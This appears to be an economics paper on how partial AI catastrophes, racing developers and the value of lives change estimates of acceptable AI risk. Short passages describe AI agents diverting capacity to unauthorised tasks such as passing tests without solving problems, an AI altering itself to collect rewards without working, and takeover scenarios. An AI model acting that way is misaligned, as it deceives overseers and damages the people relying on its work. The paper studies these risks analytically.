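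Rearranging the severities without changing the expected loss has no effect at all. A 4 percent chance of extinction, an 8 percent chance of losing half of welfare and a 40 percent chance of losing a tenth all have an expected loss of 4 percent, and the planner accepts each of them. This may seem odd for a planner with a risk aversion coefficient of 2. But gamma describes aversion to gambles with a person's consumption. Welfare is a sum over people, and the planner is indifferent to gambles with the sum as long as its expected value stays the same. (A planner with a special aversion to losing many people at once would not be.)

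The rule also tells the planner to adopt AI when catastrophe is certain (p = 1), as long as L̄ is below the cutoff. With gamma = 2, the planner would accept a disaster sure to kill 4 percent of humanity, about 320 million people, if the survivors enjoyed 10 percent growth. If AI also halved ordinary mortality, the cutoff would be 29 percent, and the planner would accept the certain death of two billion people. Few people would accept either trade, which counts against using the framework as a guide to policy. The problem doesn't show up in a binary model, because such a model leaves out partial catastrophes.

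### How long to run the AI if people survive

In Jones's first model, the planner chooses how many years to run an AI that carries a yearly risk of human extinction. Unlike extinction, a partial catastrophe leaves survivors, so it can happen more than once.

Suppose they arrive at a rate of δ a year, and each kills a share of whoever is still alive. The shares average L̄ and do not depend on one another, and the survivors' consumption per person is unaffected. After T years, the expected fraction of the population that has escaped these disasters is

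e^(−δ · L̄ · T)

This has the same form as Jones's survival probability, with δ · L̄ in place of δ. The rest of his derivation goes through unchanged, and the planner runs the AI until

v(c) = g / (δ · L̄)

where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption and g is the growth rate with AI.

With 10 percent growth and a 2 percent hazard, g/δ is 5, too low for Jones's planner to start the AI. If each event kills half the population on average, the right-hand side doubles to 10. With log utility, the planner then runs the AI for 40 years, the same as in Jones's example of a 1 percent extinction hazard. The table gives the best running time, in years, for a 2 percent hazard and several average severities.

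| Average share killed per event | Log utility | gamma = 2 | gamma = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 107 | 9.3 | 4.9 |

The planner starts only if the average share killed is below 83 percent, whatever gamma is. Below that threshold, lowering the average death toll from 80 to 50 percent adds more than 37 years with log utility, but about two with gamma = 3. A modeller who uses log utility therefore needs a much better estimate of severity than one who uses a higher gamma.

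The 40-year plan gives the same expected welfare as in the binary model, but the possible outcomes are very different. In Jones's example, there is a one in three chance that everyone dies and a two in three chance that everyone survives. If instead each event kills half of the survivors, there is a 45 percent chance of no event in 40 years, a 36 percent chance of one, and a 19 percent chance of two or more, which would leave a quarter of the population or less. The expected fraction of people left is 67 percent in both cases. The 40-year figure also assumes that the planner fixes T in advance and keeps the AI running even after it has killed half the population, whereas a real society would surely reconsider.

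### When a binary term is good enough

If p_E is the probability of extinction, p_P the probability of a partial catastrophe, and L_P the average loss share of the partial ones, then the expected loss is

p_E + p_P · L_P

A model that counts only extinction leaves out the second term, the expected loss from partial catastrophes. This is a good approximation when that term is a small share of the total expected loss, whether or not partial catastrophes are rare. A 5 percent chance of losing 2 percent of welfare adds only 0.1 percentage points to the expected loss, so a planner facing a 4 percent chance of extinction can ignore it. A partial catastrophe that destroys 10 percent of welfare has to be ten times as likely as extinction to add as much.

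Ryan Greenblatt's guesses about AI takeover fail this test. He thinks a takeover would have a 25 percent chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. If each outcome's loss share equals the share of people it kills, the planner should accept a takeover risk of up to 4.9/0.5, or about 10 percent. Counting only extinction would raise that limit to about 20 percent.

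The reply to Greenblatt that gave extinction or near-extinction a 29 percent chance comes much closer to passing, because it gave a death toll between 1 and 99 percent of humanity only an 8 percent chance. Even if these smaller disasters killed half of humanity on average, they would raise the expected share of humanity killed by only 4 percentage points, from about 29 to 33 percent.

The approximation can also be poor without affecting the decision. If someone believes the extinction risk alone is 29 percent, their estimate is already far above a 4.9 percent cutoff, so counting more harm will not change the decision. A binary model gives the wrong recommendation only if the extinction risk is below the cutoff and the full expected loss is above it.

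A modeller can keep Jones's binary formula, (1 − p) · U_AI, and account for partial catastrophes by setting p to the expected loss instead of the probability of extinction.

### Why a loss share can differ from a death toll

In Jones's formula, a 30 percent loss share can be read as the death of 30 percent of people only if growth, births and mortality stay the same for the survivors.

Survivors of a partial catastrophe might abandon AI for good. Suppose the disaster kills 10 percent of people and gamma = 2. The survivors then return to a path worth 95.1 percent of the AI future, so 0.9 × 0.951 of the value remains and the loss share is 14 percent. If AI had been going to halve mortality, the loss share would be 36 percent, because the survivors would also lose the longer lives. In that case, a catastrophe that killed nobody but permanently ended the use of AI would have a loss share of 29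 percent.

A death toll can also overstate the loss. In Jones's formula, a population that loses 10 percent of its members stays permanently 10 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. If births rose until the population returned to its old path, the loss share would be less than 10 percent.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes a scenario in which the two measures can differ widely. An AI that runs the whole economy stops working, perhaps because it has altered itself to get its rewards without doing anything. Nobody dies at that moment, but people cannot operate or maintain the factories and computers that exist by then. Survivors have to rebuild what they can, possibly amid widespread violence. Growiec and Prettner say that this "may or may not be an existential threat", depending on the state of the world when the AI stops.

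Permanent disempowerment is harder still to place on the scale. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment need not share a numerical scale, but the expected-loss rule requires one. It needs a figure for the fraction of welfare lost when people live on in comfort but have no influence over their future. In Jones's utility function that fraction is zero, so anyone who thinks control matters would have to add a value for it. The 10 percent limit on takeover risk calculated from Greenblatt's guesses is also probably too high, since it assigns no loss to the survivors.

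### What other versions of the model change

Published extensions of Jones's work have mostly changed the gains from AI, or the timing of the risk, and kept extinction as the catastrophe.

In 2024 Tom Houlden posted an extension for readers in effective altruism. He let the economy keep growing at 2 percent a year when the AI is off, and spread the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth while the AI runs and a 1 percent hazard, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. When AI growth is much faster than 10 percent, ordinary growth makes less difference, because people are already rich when the AI is switched off.

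Houlden also asked whether delaying deployment while researchers make the AI safer would raise welfare. He considered a six-month pause that lowers the annual hazard from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with 30 percent growth once the AI is running. The pause raises welfare only when gamma is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. Otherwise, the loss from the delay outweighs the gain in safety. In the best case, the pause adds 3.27 percent to the value of the future. Houlden then looked for the best length of pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in that part of the code, and correcting it revealed some worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

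Houlden comes closest to addressing severity when he lets the population grow at a rate n while the AI runs. The planner's rule then becomes v(c) = g/(δ − n), since people added offset people lost. For a planner who only adds up expected lives, under a 2 percent hazard, population growth of 1 percent a year has exactly the same effect as halving the average death toll from 100 to 50 percent. Houlden does not make this comparison himself, and his catastrophe still kills everyone. He also points out that a planner who counts this way would repeatedly accept fifty-fifty gambles between extinction and slightly more than twice the total welfare.

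Faster population growth has an even larger effect in Jones's second model. In his singularity case with gamma = 2, halving mortality raises population growth by half a percentage point and gives a cutoff of 30 percent. If AI also raised the birth rate, so that population growth rose by a full point in total, the cutoff would be 54 percent. It approaches 100 percent as the increase approaches two points, because the planner then assigns nearly infinite value to an ever larger population. Letting welfare rise less than proportionally with the number of people would prevent this. It would also make the planner care how losses are spread across outcomes, which none of the changes described so far does.

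Growiec and Prettner focus on when extinction happens. They argue that Jones treats developing AI as a one-off risk, whereas a successfully aligned AI might still go wrong later. They multiply utility at each date by the probability that humanity has survived until then. In one scenario, the hazard grows with consumption as the side effects of rapid growth accumulate. They find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to remove the risk, and might give up AI if that were impossible.

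Delaying an extinction has much the same effect as making a catastrophe less severe. In Jones's second model with gamma = 2, an extinction 20 years after adoption destroys about 68 percent of discounted welfare, counted from the date of adoption, because the people alive during those 20 years still enjoy them. The planner would therefore accept a 7.1 percent chance of it, compared with 4.9 percent for an immediate extinction. A survival probability can capture this kind of partial loss, but it cannot by itself show how much welfare a disaster with survivors would destroy.

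### Developers in a race

A planner decides for everyone, but companies and countries in a race decide separately, and severity may then drop out of the decision. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two sides racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any cognitive task that people can. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and competes for a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. The AI is safe with probability q. If it is unsafe, both sides lose D. The expected payoffs are

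Leader: (1 − S) · q · V − (1 − q) · D − I

Follower: S · q · V − (1 − q) · D

Each side deploys once leading has a higher payoff than following. The term (1 − q) · D appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the prize at which the race ends is I / ((1 − 2S) · q), which does not depend on D.

As an example with hypothetical values, let I = 10, q = 0.8 and S = 0, so that the winner takes everything. Each side deploys once the prize is worth more than 12.5. If D is 100, deployment has a negative expected value until the prize reaches 37.5. With a prize of 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each would rather lead. Raising D to 1,000 raises the break-even prize to 262.5 but leaves the deployment threshold at 12.5. The gap between the two, which Tan calls the "suicide region", widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

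The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, so holding back achieves nothing. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a different result for the period before a race begins. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

Severity also matters if each developer's speed adds to the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them have at stake, but each considers only its own losses from the hazard that its speed adds. In an illustrative scenario, the laboratories race through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule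 chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent.

A racing laboratory in this scenario accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the catastrophe destroyed only half of each laboratory's stake, avoiding a given amount of hazard would be worth at most half as much, and the laboratory would require a reduction of at least 0.166. On Gan's figures, a requirement of 0.106 already pushes research to its upper limit, where the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. A milder catastrophe would therefore make the laboratories race harder, though their expected loss would still fall from 75 percent of their stakes to about 40 percent. This extends Gan's model, which considers only total losses, but he finds a similar reaction to safety work. When every laboratory must spend 25 percent of its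 computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they all speed up, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

In Tan's model, making the loss partial changes nothing by itself, because a smaller D cancels just as a larger one does. Making the loss uneven may not change anything either. Tan assumes that both sides lose the same amount and leaves unequal losses to later work, but his equations already allow a partial answer. If one country is much more vulnerable than the other, no matter which of them deploys the AI, its larger loss appears in its payoffs from both leading and following, so it still cancels.

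What breaks the cancellation is a loss that depends on who deployed. If a failure costs the leader D_lead and the follower D_follow, the threshold becomes

[I + (1 − q) · (D_lead − D_follow)] / ((1 − 2S) · q)

In the numerical example, a leader who loses 100 while the follower loses 50 waits until the prize is worth 25, twice the original threshold. If the leader loses 50 and the follower loses 100, the threshold falls to zero, and each side deploys for any prize. A partial catastrophe can be uneven in this way, but extinction cannot, because everyone dies. A system that damages mainly its developer's own power grid would encourage caution, while a pandemic for which the developer had already stockpiled a vaccine would encourage risk-taking.

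Severity also matters if each side believes its own AI is safer than its rival's, because smaller catastrophes then give each side less reason to hurry. To a side with this belief, deploying first seems to protect the world, and the apparent benefit is D multiplied by the difference in safety. If a side puts its own q at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, a D of 100 lowers its threshold from 12.5 to zero, whereas a D of 30 lowers it only to 8.75.

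Governments could deliberately make the loss uneven by requiring the leader to post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed an AI without independent safety certification. Tan calculates that the penalty would have to equal 2D, the two sides' combined loss, to make the leader as cautious as a planner acting for both. He concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. For a disaster that people survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, D is finite and the collateral might be affordable. Even a smaller sum would raise the threshold somewhat.

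## How do lost lives compare with lost consumption?

A catastrophe might kill 5 percent of people, or it might kill nobody and leave everyone 5 percent poorer. A planner who faces both risks needs to know how large a fall in consumption is as bad as a given number of deaths. Most economic research on catastrophes considers only lost consumption, so it does not address this question. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2021) includes both kinds of loss in one model, which also appears in a late draft (Martin and Pindyck, 2020).

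In the model, population and consumption per person grow steadily until a disaster interrupts them. Disasters occur at random and can recur. Some permanently cut everyone's consumption by a random share, as a deep recession might. Others kill a random share of the population but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. The historical example of this second kind is the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, which killed 4 to 5 percent of people in Europe and the United States but, according to Martin and Pindyck, had little effect on survivors' consumption.

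### What a death costs in consumption

Martin and Pindyck use the same utility function as Jones but leave out the constant ū, which gives u(C) = C^(1−gamma) / (1−gamma), with gamma above 1. This makes everyone's utility negative. With gamma = 2, it is −1 at today's consumption and −4 at a quarter of it. They can't give the dead a utility of zero, as Jones does, because dying would then count as an improvement. Treating death as zero consumption doesn't work either, because utility would fall to minus infinity and no benefit could justify even a tiny risk of death.

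Instead they work backwards from the value of a statistical life. Suppose a person with wealth w has utility u(w) while alive, and society assigns a utility of v(w) if that person dies. When the risk of death is close to zero, the person trades wealth for survival at the rate

value of a statistical life = [u(w) − v(w)] / u′(w)

The numerator is the utility lost through death. Studies of people's choices, such as the extra pay they want for a dangerous job, put this value at 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, with an average of about 7. Let s be this multiple. Solving for v then gives

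v(w) = u(ε · w), where ε = [1 + s · (gamma − 1)]^(−1/(gamma − 1))

A death is therefore as bad as cutting a living person's consumption to a fraction ε of what it was. With s = 7 and gamma = 2, ε is one eighth, so a death is equivalent to an 88 percent loss of consumption. The loss is 74 percent for gamma = 3 and 64 percent for gamma = 4. (The draft prints 0.27 and 0.42 for ε in these two cases, but its formula gives 0.26 and 0.36.) The equivalent loss shrinks as gamma rises because a given cut in consumption does more harm, while the value of a statistical life fixes how bad a death is.

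For a disaster that kills a share x of the population, the equally bad fall in everyone's consumption is

1 − [1 + s · x · (gamma − 1)]^(−1/(gamma − 1))

If x is 5 percent and gamma is 2, the term in brackets is 1.35. Since 1/1.35 is about 0.74, killing one person in twenty is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 26 percent. The table applies the formula to other death tolls, with s = 7.

| Share of people killed | Equivalent fall in consumption, gamma = 2 | gamma = 3 | gamma = 4 |
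|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| 10% | 41% | 35% | 31% |
| 50% | 78% | 65% | 56% |
| 80% | 85% | 71% | 62% |
| 100% | 88% | 74% | 64% |

### Why very large consumption losses can count for more

In this model, each additional death adds the same amount to the total loss, but each further cut in consumption does more harm than the one before. With gamma = 2, losing the first tenth of consumption lowers utility by 0.11 units, and going from an 80 percent loss to a 90 percent loss lowers it by 5 units, compared with 7 for a death.

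When the shares are small, deaths are much worse than lost consumption. Killing a tenth of the population causes an average loss of 0.7 units per person, more than six times the loss from cutting everyone's consumption by a tenth. The ratio falls as the shares grow, and the two losses are equal at 86 percent for gamma = 2, 69 percent for gamma = 3 and 58 percent for gamma = 4. Above these shares, a loss of consumption is worse than the death of the same share of people.

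With gamma = 4, then, a planner would rather let 80 percent of people die than cut everyone's consumption by 80 percent. That is hard to accept, because an American with average consumption who lost 80 percent of it would still have about $8,000 a year, more than billions of people live on, and few would take an 80 percent chance of death to avoid that loss. The reversal probably reflects how this utility function treats poverty more than how bad real disasters would be. The comparison also assumes that nobody dies when consumption falls by 80 percent, although such a collapse would kill many people through hunger and disease.

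A separate problem with the bottom row of the table is that the conversion, which makes sense for partial catastrophes, is a poor way to value extinction. Martin and Pindyck let the utility assigned to the dead depend on consumption partly because people leave bequests and governments can redistribute their property, but if everyone dies, nobody is left to receive it.

### What society would pay to avoid pandemics and recessions

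To compare the two risks over time, Martin and Pindyck calculate willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would give up, now and permanently, to remove a risk. Their formula for pandemics looks complicated, but it reduces to the conversion formula above, with x replaced by an average

D = d / (r + d)

Here d is the share of people that pandemics kill in an average year, and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. D is the share of the population missing because of earlier pandemics, averaged over all future years with less weight on later ones.

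In the low-risk case, pandemics arrive every 50 years and kill 4 percent of people on average, roughly the US death rate in 1918–19, so d is 0.08 percent a year. With r at about 5 percent, D is 1.6 percent. For s = 7 and gamma = 3, the conversion formula gives a willingness to pay of about 10 percent of consumption. In the high-risk case, pandemics are twice as frequent and recessions also do more damage. D rises to 3.4 percent and willingness to pay to 18 percent. Martin and Pindyck take the frequency of recessions from historical data. Removing the recessions would be worth 23 percent of consumption in the low-risk case and 31 percent in the high-risk case.

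The risk of recessions accounts for a large part of the willingness to pay to avert pandemics. Without recessions, r would be 8 percent instead of 5. D would fall to 1 percent and willingness to pay to about 6 percent in the low-risk case, so recessions account for about a third of the original 10 percent. (Martin and Pindyck give both "about 40 percent" and "about a third", and their formula supports the latter.) In the high-risk case, they account for 35 percent of the original 18 percent.

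Recessions lower r because they make people poorer in the future, so extra consumption will matter more to them then. The planner therefore gives more weight to those later years, by which time most of the deaths have accumulated. Pandemics have a weaker effect on the willingness to pay to avoid recessions, accounting for about 13 percent of it in the low-risk case and 17 percent in the high-risk case.

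This result depends on how the model treats the dead. Martin and Pindyck's model treats a death as equivalent to losing a fixed percentage of consumption, even after a recession. In Jones's model, the dead always have a utility of zero, so a person made poorer by a recession loses less by dying. With that utility function, the threat of recessions would lower the share of consumption worth paying to avert a pandemic. An economy's exposure to other risks therefore may not always justify paying more to avoid an AI catastrophe that kills people.

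### Adding up the value of a life

Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the population produces enormous sums. Martin and Pindyck point out that if s = 7, the lives of the entire US population are worth about $3,000 trillion. The country's output over the next 40 years has a present value of about $800 trillion, so Americans would appear willing to pay nearly four times what they will produce in that time.

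In reply, they argue that their method uses the value of a statistical life only to set s, and that this is reasonable because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. With s set, the utility function equates the death of 5 percent of people with a loss of 26 percent of consumption, rather than the 35 percent that multiplying 5 by 7 would give, and no death toll can equal a loss of more than 100 percent of consumption.

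Even with s at only 2 or 3, they find that willingness to pay is about 4 to 9 percent of consumption, or $0.5 to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion that year. They add that willingness to pay is an upper limit, and that greatly reducing pandemic risk could cost far less.

That is a good argument for spending more on pandemics, since the conclusion would hold even if s were far off. It is less helpful for AI. If a takeover had a 10 percent chance of happening and would kill half of humanity, each person would face a 5 percent risk of death, far above the very small risks from which researchers estimate s. An earlier draft, Martin and Pindyck (2019), more cautiously called the measure "highly imperfect", because people would probably pay much more to avoid a high chance of death.

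People cannot pay more than they have, though. Martin and Pindyck cite a 2018 study by Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, who estimated from data on health and health insurance spending that the value of a statistical life is about $8.4 million, but that a person would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death. Under the conversion formula, the amount people would pay per percentage point of risk also falls as the risk grows, but by less than in the study. With gamma = 2, a person with lifetime consumption of $1.6 million would give up $1.4 million to avoid certain death.

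The choice of s affects how much AI risk a planner accepts. This parameter measures the same thing as Jones's value of a year of life, which is 6 at today's consumption. With 10 percent growth, halving that value to 3 would double the highest yearly hazard at which Jones's planner would start using AI, from 1.67 to 3.3 percent.

Other work on AI puts a much lower value on life, sometimes without stating it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the economic cost of human extinction at $487 to $600 trillion. One of its two methods sets the value of a statistical life at $50,000. The other counts only the world's total wealth, which leaves out the value of being alive. Even the higher figure, which covers all of humanity, is a fifth of the $3,000 trillion that Martin and Pindyck's calculation gives for Americans alone.

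*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 200 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses (2026) as examples of a catastrophic outcome. If the two thresholds are meant to be equally bad, the implied value of a life is $100,000. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The probability of reaching either threshold is therefore a poor guide to the expected loss unless one also knows which threshold the event would cross.

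### A pathogen or an infrastructure failure

An engineered pathogen mainly kills people, whereas a failure of power grids or payment systems mainly destroys consumption. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, make the nearest worked comparison, between a "mega-virus" and nuclear terrorism. They assume that the virus arrives every 50 years on average and kills 5 percent of people, while a nuclear attack comes twice as often and cuts consumption by 5.5 percent. With gamma = 2, society would give up 27 percent of consumption to avoid the virus and 15 percent to avoid the attack. If a life is worth only 3 times lifetime consumption, those figures fall to 13 and 14 percent.

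Pindyck and Martin count the nuclear attack only as a loss of consumption, although a bomb in a major city could kill several hundred thousand people. Leaving out the deaths matters fairly little, because killing 300,000 Americans is about as bad as a 0.6 percent fall in everyone's consumption, while the economic damage lowers consumption by 5.5 percent. An infrastructure failure with a similar death toll would also do most of its harm by reducing consumption.

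Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that a pathogen could also do serious economic damage, as COVID-19 did, and say that their model could be extended to include it. The extension is simple if both losses are permanent. With gamma = 2, killing 5 percent of people is as bad as leaving everyone with 74 percent of their consumption. If the survivors also lose 10 percent of their consumption, that falls to 0.74 × 0.9, or 67 percent, so the whole disaster is as bad as a 33 percent fall in consumption.

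However, these exchange rates change greatly in Jones's model of an AI boom. Suppose a disaster strikes just as AI arrives, and growth then continues at 10 percent a year. With gamma = 2, a disaster that kills 5 percent of people has a loss share of 5 percent. A permanent 26 percent cut in everyone's consumption, which Martin and Pindyck's formula treats as equally bad, has a loss share of only 0.9 percent. Even halving consumption reduces welfare by only 2.4 percent, because rapid growth makes people richer within nine years than they would have been without AI.

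An infrastructure failure is more serious if it also ends the boom. If it halves consumption and permanently returns growth to 2 percent, its loss share is 12 percent. Jones's planner, who accepts an expected loss of up to 4.9 percent, would tolerate a 40 percent chance of such a failure. When a disaster destroys consumption, its effect on later growth can matter more than the size of the initial fall.

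The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how the value of life changes as people get richer. Martin and Pindyck keep it at 7 times lifetime consumption, so it rises by 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in consumption. In Jones's model with gamma = 2, it rises by a little over 2 percent at today's consumption, and a person ten times richer than today would value a year of life at 69 years of consumption. The estimates that Martin and Pindyck cite suggest a rise of only 0.5 to 0.6 percent, less than in either model. If that pattern continued in a much richer world, Jones's model would understate how much consumption losses matter compared with deaths. Martin and Pindyck also note that such a slow rise is inconsistent with gamma above 1, so changing one number in the model would not correct this.

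Some households' consumption can also fall because the gains from AI go to others. In an example from *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), an asset-pricing model, AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the share going to the households it displaces. Their consumption falls by 25 percent, without any deaths. If gamma is 4, as in the example, a permanent fall of this size is as bad for them as a disaster that kills 6.5 percent of them. If gamma is 2, the equivalent is 5 percent. A planner who looked only at total consumption would not count this as a catastrophe.

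### Misalignment that destroys output

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements studies a loss of control that kills nobody. In the model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. The more capacity the agents divert, the more likely a shared loss that destroys part of the economy's output becomes.

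In this model, the severity of the loss affects its probability. An agent values both its firm's profits and its score on the unauthorised task, and the common loss reduces only the profits. A larger loss therefore makes useful work less attractive and encourages more diversion, which raises the risk. Market prices have the opposite effect. As agents divert more, firms would hire fewer workers at the old wage, so wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable.

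In Pinter's main example, the common loss destroys 99 percent of output, and the economy can settle in any of three states. Agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 percent of their capacity, and the corresponding chances of the loss are 14, 83 and 99 percent. If the loss destroys only half of output and everything else stays the same, Pinter's equations allow just one state, in which agents divert about 2 percent of their capacity and the loss has a 9 percent chance. Making the catastrophe milder therefore also makes it less likely in this example, whereas in Gan's model of racing laboratories it makes the laboratories go faster.

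Private investors do not fully account for this. With log utility, the severity of a loss does not change how much they value a given stream of future profits, because a loss that leaves them with fewer dollars makes each dollar worth proportionally more to them. They also ignore how their own investment raises everyone's risk. In the one-sector model, a small cut in AI capacity by all firms together makes people better off if agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk is not too strong. With two sectors, a general cut is not always right, because expanding AI in one sector can draw agents in the other back to useful work.

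To gauge realistic sizes, Pinter asked four language models for three assessments each of a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over one year. In their central estimates, people keep 80 to 90 percent of their income if the loss occurs, and Pinter's model then implies a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance that it does. The expected loss is at most about 0.24 percent of output. In more pessimistic answers, people keep only 25 to 60 percent of their income. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and the answers are guesses by language models, not measurements of what firms' AI agents do.

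With log utility and s = 7, permanently losing 10 to 20 percent of output is as bad as a disaster that kills 1.5 to 3 percent of people. The pessimistic range, a loss of 40 to 75 percent, is as bad as killing 7 to 20 percent. A 20 percent fall in output that fully recovered after one year would be about as bad as killing 0.08 percent of people, since a lifetime's consumption is roughly 40 times a year's.

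Pinter's dynamic version of the model includes a recovery of this kind. A 20 percent loss of income reduces saving, which leaves the economy with 20 percent less AI capacity in the next period. Useful capacity is then scarcer and more profitable, so agents divert less of it, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9 to 3.0 percent. If no further loss occurs, the risk rises again as saving gradually rebuilds the capacity.

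## What happens when extreme losses have a fat tail?

The rule that limits a planner's expected loss requires an average loss share, but under some assumptions that average is not finite. A distribution has a *fat tail* if its extreme outcomes become rare so slowly that they can dominate the average loss. If the chance of a disaster falls slowly as disasters get worse, while the harm rises quickly, the average grows without limit as worse outcomes are included.

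The best-known argument of this kind comes from Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) is about global warming, but it lists "runaway computer systems" among the few other dangers that might be comparable at their worst. The summary of Jones's AI lecture for Markus' Academy links to a 2014 article by Weitzman on fat tails and the cost of carbon emissions. Jones's own models have no fat tail, because extinction is the only catastrophe they include.

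### How limited data lead to an infinite loss

Weitzman compares the present with a single future period about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, so ln C measures growth between the two. He asks how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future. The answer is

β · E[C^(−gamma)]

where β discounts the future, E is the average over possible outcomes, and C^(−gamma) is the value of an extra unit to someone who consumes C. The poorer people might be, the more the extra unit is worth.

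Suppose first that ln C follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, which measures the spread of outcomes. The price is then

β · exp(−gamma · μ + gamma² · s² / 2)

This is finite for any s, but it rises very fast with s. With gamma = 2, uncertainty multiplies the price by 7 if s is 1, by about 3,000 if s is 2, and by 66 million if s is 3.

Nobody knows the spread s, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, which Weitzman suggests thinking of as the findings of separate studies. A run of mild outcomes is evidence against a large spread but cannot rule it out, because a large spread can also produce mild outcomes by luck. In his model, the remaining probability of very large values of s falls as s^−(n+k), where n is the number of observations and k represents the strength of prior knowledge.

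Averaging over the possible values of s makes the tail fatter. Suppose the spread s is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. A single bell curve with the same variance would give a 0.04 percent chance that consumption ends up at least 78 percent below its typical level. The mixture gives a 0.3 percent chance, about eight times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the case where s is 0.6. When s has no upper limit, the average is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a tail that shrinks only as a power of the distance from the centre.

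The last step compares how fast the probability falls with how fast the harm rises as s increases. If n + k is 10 and gamma is 2, going from s = 2 to s = 3 cuts the probability by a factor of 58 but multiplies the price by 22,000, and the imbalance grows at higher values of s. More data make the probability fall faster, but for any finite amount of data the harm eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the price is infinite.

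That result holds for any positive gamma. If gamma is above 1, the expected loss of utility is also infinite, because utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. With log utility, the price is still infinite, but the expected loss is finite because the average of ln C is finite once people have at least a little data.

Ikefuji and co-authors point out that an infinite price implies people should postpone all of their current consumption to soften future catastrophes. Weitzman doesn't recommend this. He takes the result as a sign that the answer depends on the part of the distribution people know least about.

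### Putting a value on survival

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a lowest level of consumption, D (for "death"), below which people die and utility is zero. He derives D from a parameter λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a smaller risk of its own destruction. This resembles the value of a statistical life, but it applies to civilisation, or even to all life on Earth. For gamma above 1,

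D = [1 + (gamma − 1) · λ]^(−1/(gamma − 1))

This is Martin and Pindyck's formula for converting a death into a fall in consumption, with λ in place of the value of a statistical life. Weitzman's utility function is also the same as Jones's, except that it stops at zero instead of continuing below it. Jones's numbers correspond to a λ of 6.

Weitzman's values for λ are much higher. He starts from a statistical life worth about 100 times consumption per person, which puts D at 1 percent of today's consumption when gamma is 2. He presumes the figure for civilisation is far higher, and λ = 1,000 puts D at 0.1 percent.

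Part of the gap between 6 and 100 comes from a difference in units. Jones compares a year of life with a year's consumption, while Weitzman's figure appears to compare a whole life with a year's consumption. If a disaster lowers consumption permanently, it seems better to compare a whole life with a lifetime's consumption, which gives a λ of about 6 or 7. To justify a λ in the hundreds, one would have to argue that civilisation is worth far more than the lives of the people in it.

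The choice of λ greatly affects the results. Weitzman calculates that with gamma = 2 and λ = 1,000, people would give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. The same formula gives 33 percent for λ = 100 and 3 percent for λ = 6. In Jones's second model with gamma = 3 and 10 percent growth, raising λ from 6 to 1,000 would lower the risk cutoff from 1.9 percent to about one in 8,000. A planner who accepted λ = 1,000 would turn down AI at almost any extinction risk that people discuss, with or without a fat tail.

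For any given λ, the price of a sure unit of future consumption is finite. Weitzman proves that this price grows without limit as λ grows, however much data people have, and calls this result the *dismal theorem*. He argues that imposing a bound easily removes the infinity, but that the answer then depends on the bound, which nobody knows how to choose.

### A worked example

A small example with Jones's utility function shows how sudden the change can be. With gamma = 3,

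u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

so utility is 6 today and can never exceed 6.5. Suppose a disaster kills nobody but cuts everyone's consumption to a fraction z of today's level, and that z has the density

b · z^(b−1)

for z between 0 and 1. The chance that less than a fraction z of consumption remains is then z^b, and a smaller b means a fatter tail. (Economists have fitted related power laws to past economic disasters.) This is a static illustration. It compares utility today with utility after the disaster, and it leaves out both recovery and growth from AI.

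The mean fall in consumption is 1/(b + 1). The average of 1/z² is b/(b − 2), so the average loss as a share of today's utility is

loss share = 1 / [6 · (b − 2)]

| b | Mean fall in consumption | Chance that less than a tenth remains | Loss share | Loss share if nothing counts as worse than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 29% | 0.3% | 33% | 16% |
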